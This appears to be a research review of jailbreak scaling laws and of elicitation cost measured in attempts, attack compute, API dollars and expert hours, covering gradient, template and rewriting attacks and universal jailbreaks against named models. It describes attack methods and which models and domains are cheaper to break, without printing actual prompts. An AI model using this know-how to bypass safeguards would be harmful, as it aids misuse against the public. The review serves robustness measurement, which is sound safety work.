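Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, repeatedly sampled answers to harmful requests, with and without extra text designed to push the model toward complying. Without it, the failure rate followed a power law. With it, the failure rate on many models fell much faster at large N, in line with

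1 − ASR@N ≈ C N^(−ν) e^(−μN).

Here ν is the exponent of the power law, and μ adds an exponential decline. In their explanation, μ depends on the hardest requests. If some requests have p arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and the power law continues. If the added text raises p to at least a minimum p_min for every request, then μ = −log(1 − p_min), and the exponential decline eventually dominates. With p_min = 0.1 percent, the exponential factor is 0.37 at 1,000 attempts and less than 0.0001 at 10,000.

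The models in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* range from 3 to 70 billion weights, and the pattern was similar for two ways of writing the added text and on two sets of requests. The pattern depended on how strong the attack was relative to the model's safety training. Under attack, Llama-3.2-3B departed clearly from the power law, while a stronger model that Halder and colleagues call GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed close to it. If Halder and colleagues are right, an attacker who can raise every request's chance of success well above zero needs far fewer attempts to reach high thresholds than a power law would predict.

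Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, published in September, rejects the fixed power law even for plain random variation. Biroli's trap model borrows from the physics of glass, where particles sit in traps and occasionally escape. To produce a harmful answer, the language model must get over a barrier. Part of the barrier belongs to the request, and part depends on the particular random variation of the prompt:

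p = e^(−A − H/T).

A is the request's own barrier, H is the part that changes with each variation, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. Averaging over the variations gives each request a single effective barrier E, and the request's average success probability is e^(−E). In Biroli's data, E roughly followed a normal distribution across requests.

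That rules out a fixed exponent. When E is normally distributed, very low values of p are rarer than under any power law, so the failure rate falls faster and faster as N grows. Biroli measured the local exponent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is the steepness of the failure-rate curve at a given N on logarithmic axes. With one judge, the exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.63 at 300 and 0.89 at 3,000, with no sign of leveling off.

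The spread of E matters as well as its average. The fitted average and standard deviation were 3.07 and 0.55 for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and 4.40 and 1.76 for the 7B version. For a typical request, p was about 4.6 percent on the smaller model and 1.2 percent on the larger, a fourfold difference. For a request two standard deviations harder than average, p was 1.5 percent on the smaller model and under 0.04 percent on the larger, a more than fortyfold difference. Most of the larger model's advantage over many attempts therefore comes from its hardest requests.

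Biroli then fitted the model to 100 variations of each request and extrapolated to 10,000. The predicted failure rates were off by a factor of about 1.2 on average for both Qwen models. A Beta distribution like SABER's, fitted to the same data, was off by a factor of 1.6 on the smaller model and 1.9 on the larger. Feng and colleagues tested a tenfold extrapolation, so their result doesn't conflict with this hundredfold one. Biroli's evidence comes from open models with 3 to 9 billion weights, and the main attack added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which requires access to the weights. A smaller check with random character changes, which anyone can make, supported the same general form with different fitted numbers.

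Biroli attributes the exponential crossover to the size of the test set. Any finite set has a hardest request. Once the attacker has made enough attempts to break even that one, the chance that it remains unbroken falls exponentially, so the average does too. The invented French test behaves this way between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts, even though the model does not change. To check this explanation, Biroli computed the curve for random subsets of the 400 requests. Each subset followed the fitted law at first and then departed from it, with larger subsets departing later.

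This is convincing for Biroli's own data, but it less clearly refutes the result by Halder and colleagues, because the trap model covers only random variation and Biroli explicitly leaves out attacks that optimize the added text step by step. Such text might lift every request above some minimum. Repeating the subset test on the data from Halder and colleagues would help settle this. If the break moved to larger N as requests were added, it would be an effect of the test set, and if it stayed at the same N, the minimum would be real.

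### Failures too rare to see

Developers often need to know about failures that never appeared in testing. If 100 attempts to jailbreak a request have all failed, the request may be impossible to jailbreak this way, or each attempt may have a success probability p of 3 percent, in which case all 100 would still fail about 5 percent of the time. The elicitation cost is completely different in these two cases.

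Feng and colleagues give a formula for the case in which a share π of the requests is truly unbreakable:

ASR@N ≈ (1 − π) (1 − c N^(−α)),

where c stands for the constant from before. The curve now levels off at 1 − π. If 30 percent of the requests were unbreakable, no number of attempts would reach a 90 percent ASR, whereas the plain power law always gives a finite answer. A test with 100 attempts per request can hardly tell an unbreakable request from one with p = 0.01 percent. In a check on a second set of 200 requests, Biroli found that 135 never produced an answer that both judges counted as harmful in 1,950 attempts. All the forecasting methods did almost equally well there, so the data gave no reason to prefer one tail over another.

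Apart from errors caused by unbreakable requests, the known forecasting errors mostly underestimate attack success. The forecasts by Hughes and colleagues were too low for the models with the highest final ASR, SABER's remaining errors are more often underestimates, and Biroli's rising exponent means that a power law fitted early will predict too few successes later. Fixed power laws have therefore tended to overestimate how many attempts a jailbreak takes. An extrapolated number of attempts may make a model look safer than it is, particularly when the target lies more than ten times beyond the measured range.

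Judge errors distort the results most in the same region. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless answers, a request that the model always handles safely has a 50 percent chance of being wrongly counted as a success within 693 attempts. Biroli had 500 answers from the smaller Qwen model checked by hand. Only 14 percent of those flagged by the main judge, Granite Guardian, were harmful, compared with 79 percent for a stricter judge. On the 20 hardest requests, 2 of the 97 answers that Granite Guardian alone had flagged were harmful. The measured success rate on those requests was therefore mostly the judge's error rate, and those requests determined where the curve turned exponential.

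False positives can also flatten a curve. Hughes and colleagues stopped attacking a request once their classifier flagged an answer as a success, then reviewed the flagged answers by hand. When they overturned a success, the attack on that request had already ended. For Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, this produced a plateau that looked like a limit on the attack.

Better sampling can improve estimates of α somewhat. Adding requests can help more than adding attempts, because the shape of the tail depends on how many hard requests there are. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, Feng and colleagues got the steadiest estimates from about 1,000 requests with 10 attempts each. This only works if the new requests resemble the old ones, because α depends on both the requests and the model.

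Other researchers estimate the probability of a rare answer separately for each prompt. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) counts how many answers a model generates before an unsafe one appears, and treats the count as survival data. If no unsafe answer appears within the sampling budget, the count is censored, meaning it is known only to exceed the budget. The method aims to give a lower bound on the count for each prompt.

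*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling. The evaluator makes an unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful answers often, and then weights each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model is to produce it. If the unsafe version gives an answer with a probability of one in ten and the original gives it with a probability of one in a million, that answer counts as 1/100,000 of a harmful answer. This lets the evaluator study failures that direct sampling might never find. Such failures matter for a model that handles billions of queries a day, because a failure rate of one in ten million would produce about a hundred failures per billion queries.

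Both methods start from prompts the evaluator already has, so even an exact estimate gives only the number of attempts needed when repeating one prompt. This number is an upper bound on the attempts needed, because a different attack might succeed in fewer.

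## Cost in attack compute

Counting attempts treats every prompt as if it took the same amount of compute, which is reasonable only if the attacker uses a single method. Filling in a ready-made template takes almost no compute, while some attacks run the target model more than a hundred times to prepare one prompt. To compare such attacks, Ehghaghi and colleagues measured their compute in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs on decimal numbers. One TFLOP is a trillion of these operations.

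### The price of one step

A language model with N weights performs about 2NL operations to process L tokens, because each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. This is called a forward pass. An attack that uses gradients also needs a backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass.

Ehghaghi and colleagues compared three attacks. The template attack puts the harmful request into one of eight ready-made framings. In the rewriting attack, a second language model sees the failed prompt and the target's answer and writes a new prompt. The gradient search adds a short string to the request and uses the target's weights to look for changes that make compliance more likely. The cost of one step is

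templates: 2N_M L_gen + 2N_J L_J

rewriting: the template cost + 2N_A L_A

gradient search: the template cost + 131 × 2N_M L_opt.

The subscripts M, J and A stand for the target model, the judge and the attacker's own model. L_gen is the length of the target's answer, L_J the length of the text the judge reads, L_A the length of the text the attacker's model handles, and L_opt the length of the request plus the added string. Each step of the search tests 128 candidate strings, and Ehghaghi and colleagues count the gradient as another three forward passes, for a total of 131.

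Suppose the target and the judge each have 8 billion weights, the request with its added string is 100 tokens long, the answer is 250 tokens, and the judge reads 2,000 tokens. These lengths are close to the averages in the experiments. Writing the answer then takes 4 TFLOPs, and the gradient search adds 210. In the target model alone, a gradient step uses about 53 times as much compute as a template attempt, and it would use over 130 times as much if the request and the answer were equally long. The judge adds 32 TFLOPs to every step of every attack, which brings the totals to 36 TFLOPs for a template attempt and 246 for a gradient step and reduces the ratio to about seven. An attacker who reads the answers personally doesn't need a judge model, so the relative advantage of templates is larger for that attacker than the published figures suggest.

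Those figures are also lower than the formulas imply. Before any post-training of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion weights, template attacks reached a 50 percent success rate at 9.2 TFLOPs and gradient search reached it at 59.3. According to the formulas, a single step should already take about 36 TFLOPs with templates and 246 with gradient search. The reported figures are both too low by a factor of about four, so the ratios between attacks are more reliable than the absolute amounts.

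### Nine models, three attacks

The experiments covered ten open models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights and two standard collections of harmful requests, HarmBench (200 requests) and JailbreakBench (100). Ehghaghi and colleagues ran each combination ten times with different random seeds and at most ten steps per request. Their cost curves, which they call risk-compute curves, use average compute per request as the budget. The table gives the compute, in TFLOPs, at which each HarmBench curve reached 50 percent, with the success rate after ten steps in parentheses. JailbreakBench produced very similar rankings.

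| Model | Gradient search | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, pretrained only | 59.3 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.2 (100%) |
| + supervised fine-tuning | not reached (31%) | not reached (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| + preference training | 521.2 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
| + reinforcement learning | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
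| Qwen2.5 3B | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Qwen3-4B | not reached (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

Attacks on the tenth model, Qwen3-8B, tested whether an attacker can search on one model and attack another. Strings that the gradient search found on the smallest Qwen2.5 model worked on 15 percent of the requests to Qwen3-8B. The success rate rose in the first few steps and then leveled off well short of 50 percent. This attack takes very little compute because each candidate string runs through a model one sixteenth the size of the target.

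The paper reports average efficiency, the measure based on the area under the curve, in success per TFLOP. But its formula gives a plain success rate, so the researchers presumably divided by compute a second time. The values are hard to compare between attacks, because ten gradient steps use far more compute than ten templates.

### More training, lower cost

Tulu 3 was hardest to jailbreak after supervised fine-tuning, the earliest stage of its post-training. After preference training, the gradient search and the rewriting attack could both reach the 50 percent mark, and reinforcement learning further reduced the compute needed to attack the model. Template attacks needed half as much compute against the final version as they did after supervised fine-tuning. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the decline to preference data that included few attacks, and to rewards that only marked answers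 as right or wrong and so did little to reinforce careful refusals. They didn't test either explanation. A developer who measures only the final version could miss that an earlier one was harder to jailbreak.

The figure of 521 TFLOPs is sensitive to the choice of success threshold. After ten steps, the gradient search had succeeded on 52 percent of requests to the preference-trained model and 54 percent of requests to the final one. With a threshold of 55 percent, the costs for both models would be censored, as the cost after supervised fine-tuning already is.

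Between the smallest and the largest Qwen2.5 model, the compute needed for 50 percent grew 20-fold under the gradient search and 2.8-fold under templates. Much of that difference arises because a gradient step takes more compute on a larger model. At the lengths used above, a step on the largest model takes about five times as much compute as on the smallest, so the attack needed only about four times as many steps. The compute for a template attempt hardly changes with the size of the target, because most of it goes to the judge, and templates needed about two and a half times as many attempts. Larger models therefore resisted both attacks better, but the gap between the two attacks is smaller when measured in steps and attempts than in compute.

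The extra safety training in Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a form of reinforcement learning, raised the compute needed for rewriting attacks by 43 percent and for template attacks by 16 percent. But it made the gradient search more effective, raising its success rate after ten steps from 36 to 67 percent. Ehghaghi and colleagues think this happened because the safety training used attacks written in natural language, while the gradient search produces strings unlike any in that training. This mismatch would explain why the training didn't help against the gradient search, but it less obviously explains why the training made the model more vulnerable.

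The gains were also uneven across subjects. With templates, reaching 50 percent on the safety-trained model took about five times as much compute for harassment as for cybercrime. For cybercrime and illegal activities, attacks on the safety-trained model were more efficient on average than attacks on the original.

### Which model is hardest to attack?

How a model ranks depends on the attack. Qwen3-4B is one of only two models in the table that resisted the gradient search, but it ranks sixth of nine under templates and seventh under rewriting. If the attacker can choose the attack, a model's elicitation cost is the lowest figure in its row, which at a 50 percent threshold is always the template figure. By this measure, the nine models range from 8.2 to 52.4 TFLOPs, a much narrower range than in the gradient column, and the safety training on Qwen3-4B is a small improvement. At a 70 percent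 threshold, templates no longer succeed against the preference-trained Tulu 3 within ten steps, but rewriting does.

Ten steps is also a very short test for some attacks. Ten random draws from eight templates cover about six of them on average, so by then the template attack has tried most of its options. A gradient search improves the same string step by step and may have barely started, so "Not reached" in that column is weak evidence of resistance. Compute is not much of an obstacle either, since the gradient runs took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics card for 200 requests, or one to three minutes per request.

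### Attack compute against training compute

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, ran gradient searches of up to 128 steps, mostly against classifiers. To make the classifiers, they trained language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion weights to sort text, for example into spam and legitimate email. An attack succeeds if it makes the classifier mislabel a text it had labeled correctly. These attacks are less like eliciting a suppressed behavior than jailbreaks are, but a program can check every result without a judge, and even very small models can classify text.

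The success rate ρ rose smoothly with the attacker's compute κ, which Howe and colleagues describe with straight lines of the form

log₁₀[ρ / (1 − ρ)] = a log₁₀ κ + b.

When success is rare, ρ is about 10^b κ^a. When it is nearly certain, the failure rate is about 10^(−b) κ^(−a), a power law like the one for repeated prompts. Solving for the compute at a threshold τ gives

κ = [τ / ((1 − τ) 10^b)]^(1/a).

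An attacker therefore needs 9^(1/a) times as much compute to go from 50 to 90 percent success, where a is the slope. This factor is 9 if a is 1 and 81 if a is 0.5. The slope was often smaller for larger models, though not in every task.

Size alone did not reliably protect models from attack. When classifying film reviews, the smallest model failed under attack almost every time and the largest less than 20 percent of the time. In the spam task, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million, and size made no difference in a task that compared the lengths of two words.

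Adversarial training worked much better. The developer attacks the model, adds the attacked examples to the training data with the correct labels, trains the model on them and repeats the cycle. Five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90 percent to below 20 percent on several tasks. Larger models needed fewer examples than smaller ones to become equally robust, but they needed more compute because each example took more to process.

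Howe and colleagues then measured how the compute an attacker needs for a 2 percent success rate grows with the compute the developer uses for adversarial training. On logarithmic axes, the slope was below 1 for every model size. They plot the slopes without giving numerical values, but a slope of 0.5, for example, would mean that when the developer quadruples training compute, the attacker only has to double theirs to keep the same success rate. Because the slope is below 1, the success rate rises if both sides double their compute.

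A slope below 1 favors the attacker in the long run, but the attacker may still need more compute than the developer today. The developer also runs the training only once, whereas the attack compute in this comparison is for a single input, so an attacker with a thousand inputs needs a thousand times as much.

Larger models took more compute to attack relative to the compute used to defend them. Howe and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently large model with enough adversarial training could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. This extrapolation assumes that the attacker uses the kind of attack the developer trained against. Larger models kept most of their protection when the attack string moved from the end of the text to a point 90 percent of the way through, but no model reliably did when it moved to the beginning.

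*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, October 2026) reanalyzed these data to find how the compute a developer needs for defense grows with model size. The compute needed to bring the attack success rate under 10 percent grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of weights, with a 95 percent interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times larger would need about four times as much compute for adversarial training but ten times as much for pretraining, so defense would take less compute relative to pretraining as models grow. The training recipe differed between model sizes, which may have affected the exponent. Canale also kept the target at 10 percent and the attacker's budget fixed, so the result doesn't change the slope that Howe and colleagues found.

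### Letting the model think longer

A developer can also use more compute when the model answers, by letting a reasoning model write a longer chain of thought first. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on two OpenAI models from 2024, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against the attacks.

Many of the tests used simple rules. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker tried to make it answer 42. Zaremba and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning and the attacker's resources (passage length, number of attempts or optimization steps). More resources helped the attacker, but at any fixed level the success rate generally fell toward zero as the model reasoned longer. They report these results as heat maps and give no exponents.

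They also had forty people try to jailbreak o1-preview at five reasoning levels without knowing which level they faced. A successful attack took 11.0 attempts on average at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The average was about 16 at all three levels in between, so the increase was uneven. Each average is based on only 20 successful prompts. When the researchers tried successful prompts at the other levels, 36 percent worked at the lowest and 19 percent at the highest.

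For harmful requests, longer reasoning made the models steadily more robust against a fixed set of 35 known jailbreak techniques. It made little difference against an automated attacker that learned from its failures, which succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous rules. The attacker could remove the harmful intent from a request until answering it no longer clearly broke OpenAI's policy, and the judge still counted the answer as a successful attack. If so, part of the failure comes from how success was measured, which longer reasoning can't fix.

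Open models followed the same pattern. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang et al., 2025) varied the reasoning length of twelve of them from 100 to 16,000 tokens. QwQ-32B ignored about 35 percent of instructions planted in a document with the shortest reasoning and 75 percent with the longest. But Qwen3-8B refused about 70 percent of harmful requests however long it reasoned.

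Whether a model refuses may usually be settled before its reasoning starts. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of four open models at the first token of their reasoning. The classifier predicted eventual refusal with a balanced accuracy of 76 to 88 percent, where guessing gives 50. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning. In three of the models, more reasoning tended to increase compliance with harmful requests. With more reasoning, the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, complied less but also refused more harmless requests. Forcing the models to reason past their natural stopping point changed little. The study used fixed prompts, so its results don't show whether an adaptive attacker would have needed more attempts.

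At least one adaptive attack became much less effective when the model reasoned before answering. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) reports that a multi-turn attack succeeded on 97 percent of requests to Kimi K2 in standard mode and 42 percent in thinking mode. For GPT-5, *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) reports success rates of 14 percent with minimal reasoning, 23 percent with low and zero with medium. The zero result gives only a lower bound on the attack cost at the medium setting, and the rise from minimal to low is a reason not to assume that success falls steadily as reasoning increases.

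Manipulated images are another weak point. In 46 percent of attempts, images that attackers had optimized against a different model fooled a version of o1 that accepts images. With the most reasoning, they still fooled it 39 percent of the time. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, argue that reasoning helps only if the model can already make sense of the manipulated input. They found that longer reasoning added little robustness to an open model until they adversarially trained the part that processes images, after which it added a good deal. In their view, the two defenses work best together, and a developer who relies only on longer reasoning may gain little robustness.

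Reasoning also gives the attacker a new target. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to manipulate. They also found that, at all but the lowest level, attacks succeeded more often when the model had reasoned for unusually long than when it had reasoned for a typical time, apparently because it had become stuck in unproductive loops.

Longer reasoning can make a model more vulnerable if the attacker can read that reasoning. Wu and colleagues counted a failure whenever the forbidden content appeared anywhere in the chain of thought. By this measure, a 14-billion-parameter model's resistance to planted instructions fell from about 90 percent at 100 tokens to under 20 percent at 16,000, and resistance to harmful requests fell by 20 to 40 points across the models. Each extra token is another chance for forbidden content to appear, much like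 each extra attempt when an attacker repeats a prompt. How much this matters depends on whether the attacker can use the content of the reasoning.

All of these defenses rely on the provider to set the length of the reasoning. Someone who has the weights can cut it off after 100 tokens, as Wu and colleagues did in their experiments. By the 2NL formula, a model with 32 billion weights uses about 1,000 TFLOPs for 16,000 tokens of reasoning and about 6 for 100. An attacker with the weights can therefore avoid most of the compute that the provider uses on every request, including harmless ones.

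## Cost in money and expert hours

Someone who attacks a model through its provider can't see how much computation each answer takes, but does get a bill. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), written for the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, uses such bills to estimate the cost of jailbreaking four deployed models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures effort in hours of expert work instead.

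Both costs depend on the provider's filters and any monitoring of the model's reasoning, as well as on the model's training. A high cost can therefore come from good filters even when training has barely suppressed the behavior.

### Pricing a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, reusable ones that work on most harmful requests in a domain, with the threshold set at 75 percent. It tested 72 requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources. These techniques combine in over 100 million ways, and the researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random. An experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to test them, put together another 500.

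Running all 1,500 candidates on every request would have cost too much, so each was first tested on 8 requests per domain. Candidates that succeeded on at least half were tested on 24 others, and those that again succeeded on at least half were tested on all 72.

To estimate what an attacker would pay, Timm and colleagues imagine someone who works through the candidates in random order. This attacker tries each one on 8 requests, drops it if fewer than 4 succeed, and tests the survivors on 103 requests in total. The search ends with the first candidate that succeeds on 75 percent of them. The expected cost is

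cost = c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × n × r,

where c is the average price of one attempt, s is the share of candidates that survive the first 8 requests, n is the average number of candidates the attacker works through, and r is a correction for near-duplicates. In an invented example, an attempt costs $0.02 and 5 percent of candidates survive, so the attacker makes 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts per candidate on average. With 100 candidates and a correction of 1.5, the search costs 0.02 × 12.75 × 100 × 1.5, or about $38. If the attacker tested every candidate on all 103 requests, the same search would cost $309.

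The figure of 103 requests is the smallest sample that can distinguish a jailbreak that works 85 percent of the time from one that works 75 percent of the time, with a 5 percent risk of passing the weaker one and a 20 percent risk of missing the stronger one. The same calculation gives 142 requests at a threshold of 60 percent and 25 at a threshold of 90 percent. The smaller sample is one reason the estimated cost falls as the threshold rises, which can't happen with elicitation cost as defined earlier. Much of FAR.AI's dollar figure is the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable, and an impatient attacker could skip some of that testing.

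The correction for near-duplicates is harder to justify. Timm and colleagues raise the cost when the successful candidates share many techniques, because they consider a model with ten unrelated weaknesses more exposed than one with a single weakness that ten similar jailbreaks exploit. That makes sense as a measure of exposure, since a developer could presumably fix ten similar jailbreaks at once. But an attacker who draws at random from the same pool finds a working candidate equally soon whether the successful ones are similar or unrelated.

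### Results for four models

For its headline figures, FAR.AI instead divides the total spent on random search against a model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. This gives a cost per universal jailbreak of about $58 for Grok 4.5, where 63 of the 1,000 random candidates worked in at least one domain, and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where 18 did. The researchers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, even with the red-teamer's 500 candidates, and put the cost for both at more than about $14,200.

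The table shows estimates from the formula, which appears in an appendix and gives different figures for the same models. The formula describes one attacker who needs one jailbreak for one domain, and it includes the longer confirmation test and the correction for near-duplicates. The percentages in parentheses come from a separate check, in which Timm and colleagues sent the harmful requests without any jailbreak and recorded how often the provider's system blocked them before the model generated anything.

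| Type of threat | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 (39%) | $307 (1%) | over $14,200 (1%) | over $14,200 (100%) |
| Biological | over $14,200 (82%) | over $14,200 (99%) | over $14,200 (90%) | over $14,200 (100%) |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 (6%) | $393 (0%) | over $14,200 (11%) | over $14,200 (100%) |
| Explosive | $164 (0%) | $316 (0%) | over $14,200 (8%) | over $14,200 (100%) |
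| Cyber | $206 (0%) | $581 (0%) | over $14,200 (88%) | over $14,200 (100%) |

Biology is the only domain where no model had a measurable cost and the only one where all four providers blocked most plain requests in advance. Gemini's system blocked almost nothing in the other domains, and a jailbreak there cost a few hundred dollars. Filters therefore probably account for much of the high cost in biology. GPT-5.6 Sol's system blocked only 1 percent of plain chemical requests in advance, so the model's resistance in the chemical domain must come from training or from a monitor that acts later. The provider's system stopped every plain request to Claude Fable 5 before the model could respond, so its result is very weak evidence of how deeply training suppressed the behavior.

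When each request was repeated ten times without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of the 180 more technical requests. The other three models answered at most one of these. None of the four answered any of the other 180 requests, in which the harmful intent was more obvious.

The choice of accounting can change which domain looks weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, puts the cost of a cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $24, the model's lowest figure for any domain. In the appendix, the same jailbreak costs $206, more than in any other domain where Grok had a measurable cost. But Grok 4.5 remained the least expensive model to jailbreak, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro, at every setting of the formula that Timm and colleagues tried.

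The dollar amounts cover only the provider's charges for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and they leave out the attacker's time. Both omissions matter because a skilled attacker needs far fewer candidates. Of the red-teamer's 500 candidates, 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 231 were for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At those rates, an attacker would try one or two candidates on average before finding one that works, compared with about 16 for Grok and 56 for Gemini when choosing at random. FAR.AI therefore describes the figures in its announcement as a measure of how hard an attack is to find, not a market price.

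Some public results for newer models use a different unit. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026, this was 5.7 percent for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra on requests about chemical weapons. If every request were equally hard, a 50 percent chance of at least one success would take about 12 attempts on Gemini 4 Neon and 49 on GPT-6.2 Astra. Converting these figures into dollars, the unit FAR.AI uses, would require the price of an attempt. A single success is also much less than a universal jailbreak.

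### When the search finds nothing

The $14,200 figure is a censored cost, meaning that the search established only a lower bound. It relies on a rule of thumb called the rule of three. If 0.3 percent of possible combinations were universal jailbreaks, a random sample of 1,000 would miss them all about 5 percent of the time, since 0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05. After 1,000 failures, the researchers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true share is below 0.3 percent. An attacker would then have to try at least 333 candidates on average, and the formula converts that number into dollars.

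The conversion seems to assume that almost every candidate goes through the full confirmation test. The bound is $14,200 whether or not the attacker first screens candidates on 8 requests, although screening reduces the estimates for Grok and Gemini by a factor of 4 to 11. If nearly all candidates failed the screen, the attacker would make about 8 attempts per candidate instead of 103, and the formula would give a bound of roughly $1,100. The $14,200 bound is also the same for all four models, even though the formula includes each model's price per attempt.

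This affects the comparison between models. FAR.AI reports that the cost varies more than a hundredfold, and $14,200 is indeed more than a hundred times $58. But if the bound does assume full confirmation, it is fairer to compare it with the cost of attacking Grok 4.5 when the attacker confirms every candidate. That cost has a median of $925 across the five domains, so the gap is about fifteenfold. The true gap could still be much larger, because nobody knows how far the costs for the two stronger models exceed the bound.

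Errors by the automated judges may well have hidden some jailbreaks, and they make the biology results the least certain. Three judges scored each answer, and all three had to count it as a success. When people checked 600 answers by hand, they found that the judges had wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of the harmless ones and missed 23.6 percent of the successful jailbreaks. If the judges miss that share of every jailbreak's successes, a jailbreak must work on about 98 percent of requests to score 75 percent. In biology they missed 33 percent, so at that rate even a perfect jailbreak would score only about 67 percent and fail. The misses can't be spread that evenly, because the red-teamer's candidates included ten universal biology jailbreaks for the earlier Grok 4.3.

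The biggest gap in the test is that Timm and colleagues excluded every method that adjusts the prompt based on the target's responses, because running such a search for so many candidates and requests would have cost too much. They note that these methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed prompts tend to stop making progress. The bound of $14,200 therefore applies only to attackers who draw fixed combinations at random from FAR.AI's collection, and an attacker who adapts might pay less.

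### Expert hours

Human experts adapt constantly. The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. In its best-known comparison, the institute tested two leading models, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. The earlier model took 10 minutes to jailbreak and the later one took more than 7 hours, about forty times as long. By then, the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

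The two times measure different kinds of work. The expert took ten minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in the first model, but the seven hours spent on the second included developing a new jailbreak. Anyone who later obtained that jailbreak could presumably use it in minutes too. Part of the fortyfold increase therefore reflects the lack of a known attack on the newer model. This is a real improvement, but it may last only until someone publishes the jailbreak.

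Davies (2025), who works at the institute, calls expert time "a pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks*. It depends on who is attacking, and the institute's team had already spent two years on jailbreaks. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than 7 hours for a similar attack. The team also keeps improving. Davies says that whenever defenses got better, the attackers developed more sophisticated methods, so a model that takes 7 hours to jailbreak one year might take the same team less time the next. The defenses could therefore have improved even if the time stays constant across several generations of models.

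The time also depends heavily on what the attacker asks for. One model took about 5 hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about 5 hours. Davies attributes these differences mainly to how much effort each company put into protecting particular subjects. In data from a public competition, general capability, as measured by a standard science test, explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

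If the differences come from dedicated filters, we can learn little from them about the model's own training, as with FAR.AI's results in biology. The institute's experts jailbroke open-weight models much faster than well-defended closed ones, which supports the view that filters are the cause. But an attacker with the weights can remove both the filters and the trained refusals, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

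Results from 2026 suggest that several hours were still enough to jailbreak some of the best-defended models. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. Penligent, a security company, describes a similar outcome for GPT-5.6, based on OpenAI's documentation. The institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones it was told about, and the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

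FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This is compatible with the institute's results, because OpenAI changed its safeguards after the institute's tests and FAR.AI used only fixed prompts. But the two sets of results show how misleading a censored cost can be. Six hours of expert work would cost $1,200 at a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, which is less than a tenth of FAR.AI's bound for GPT-5.6 Sol. The real cost would be higher for anyone who first had to acquire the experts' skills and tools.

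Software can also replace some of the expert's time. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. An attack with such a tool requires more queries and computation but fewer expert hours. The technique is one of the adaptive methods that FAR.AI left out.

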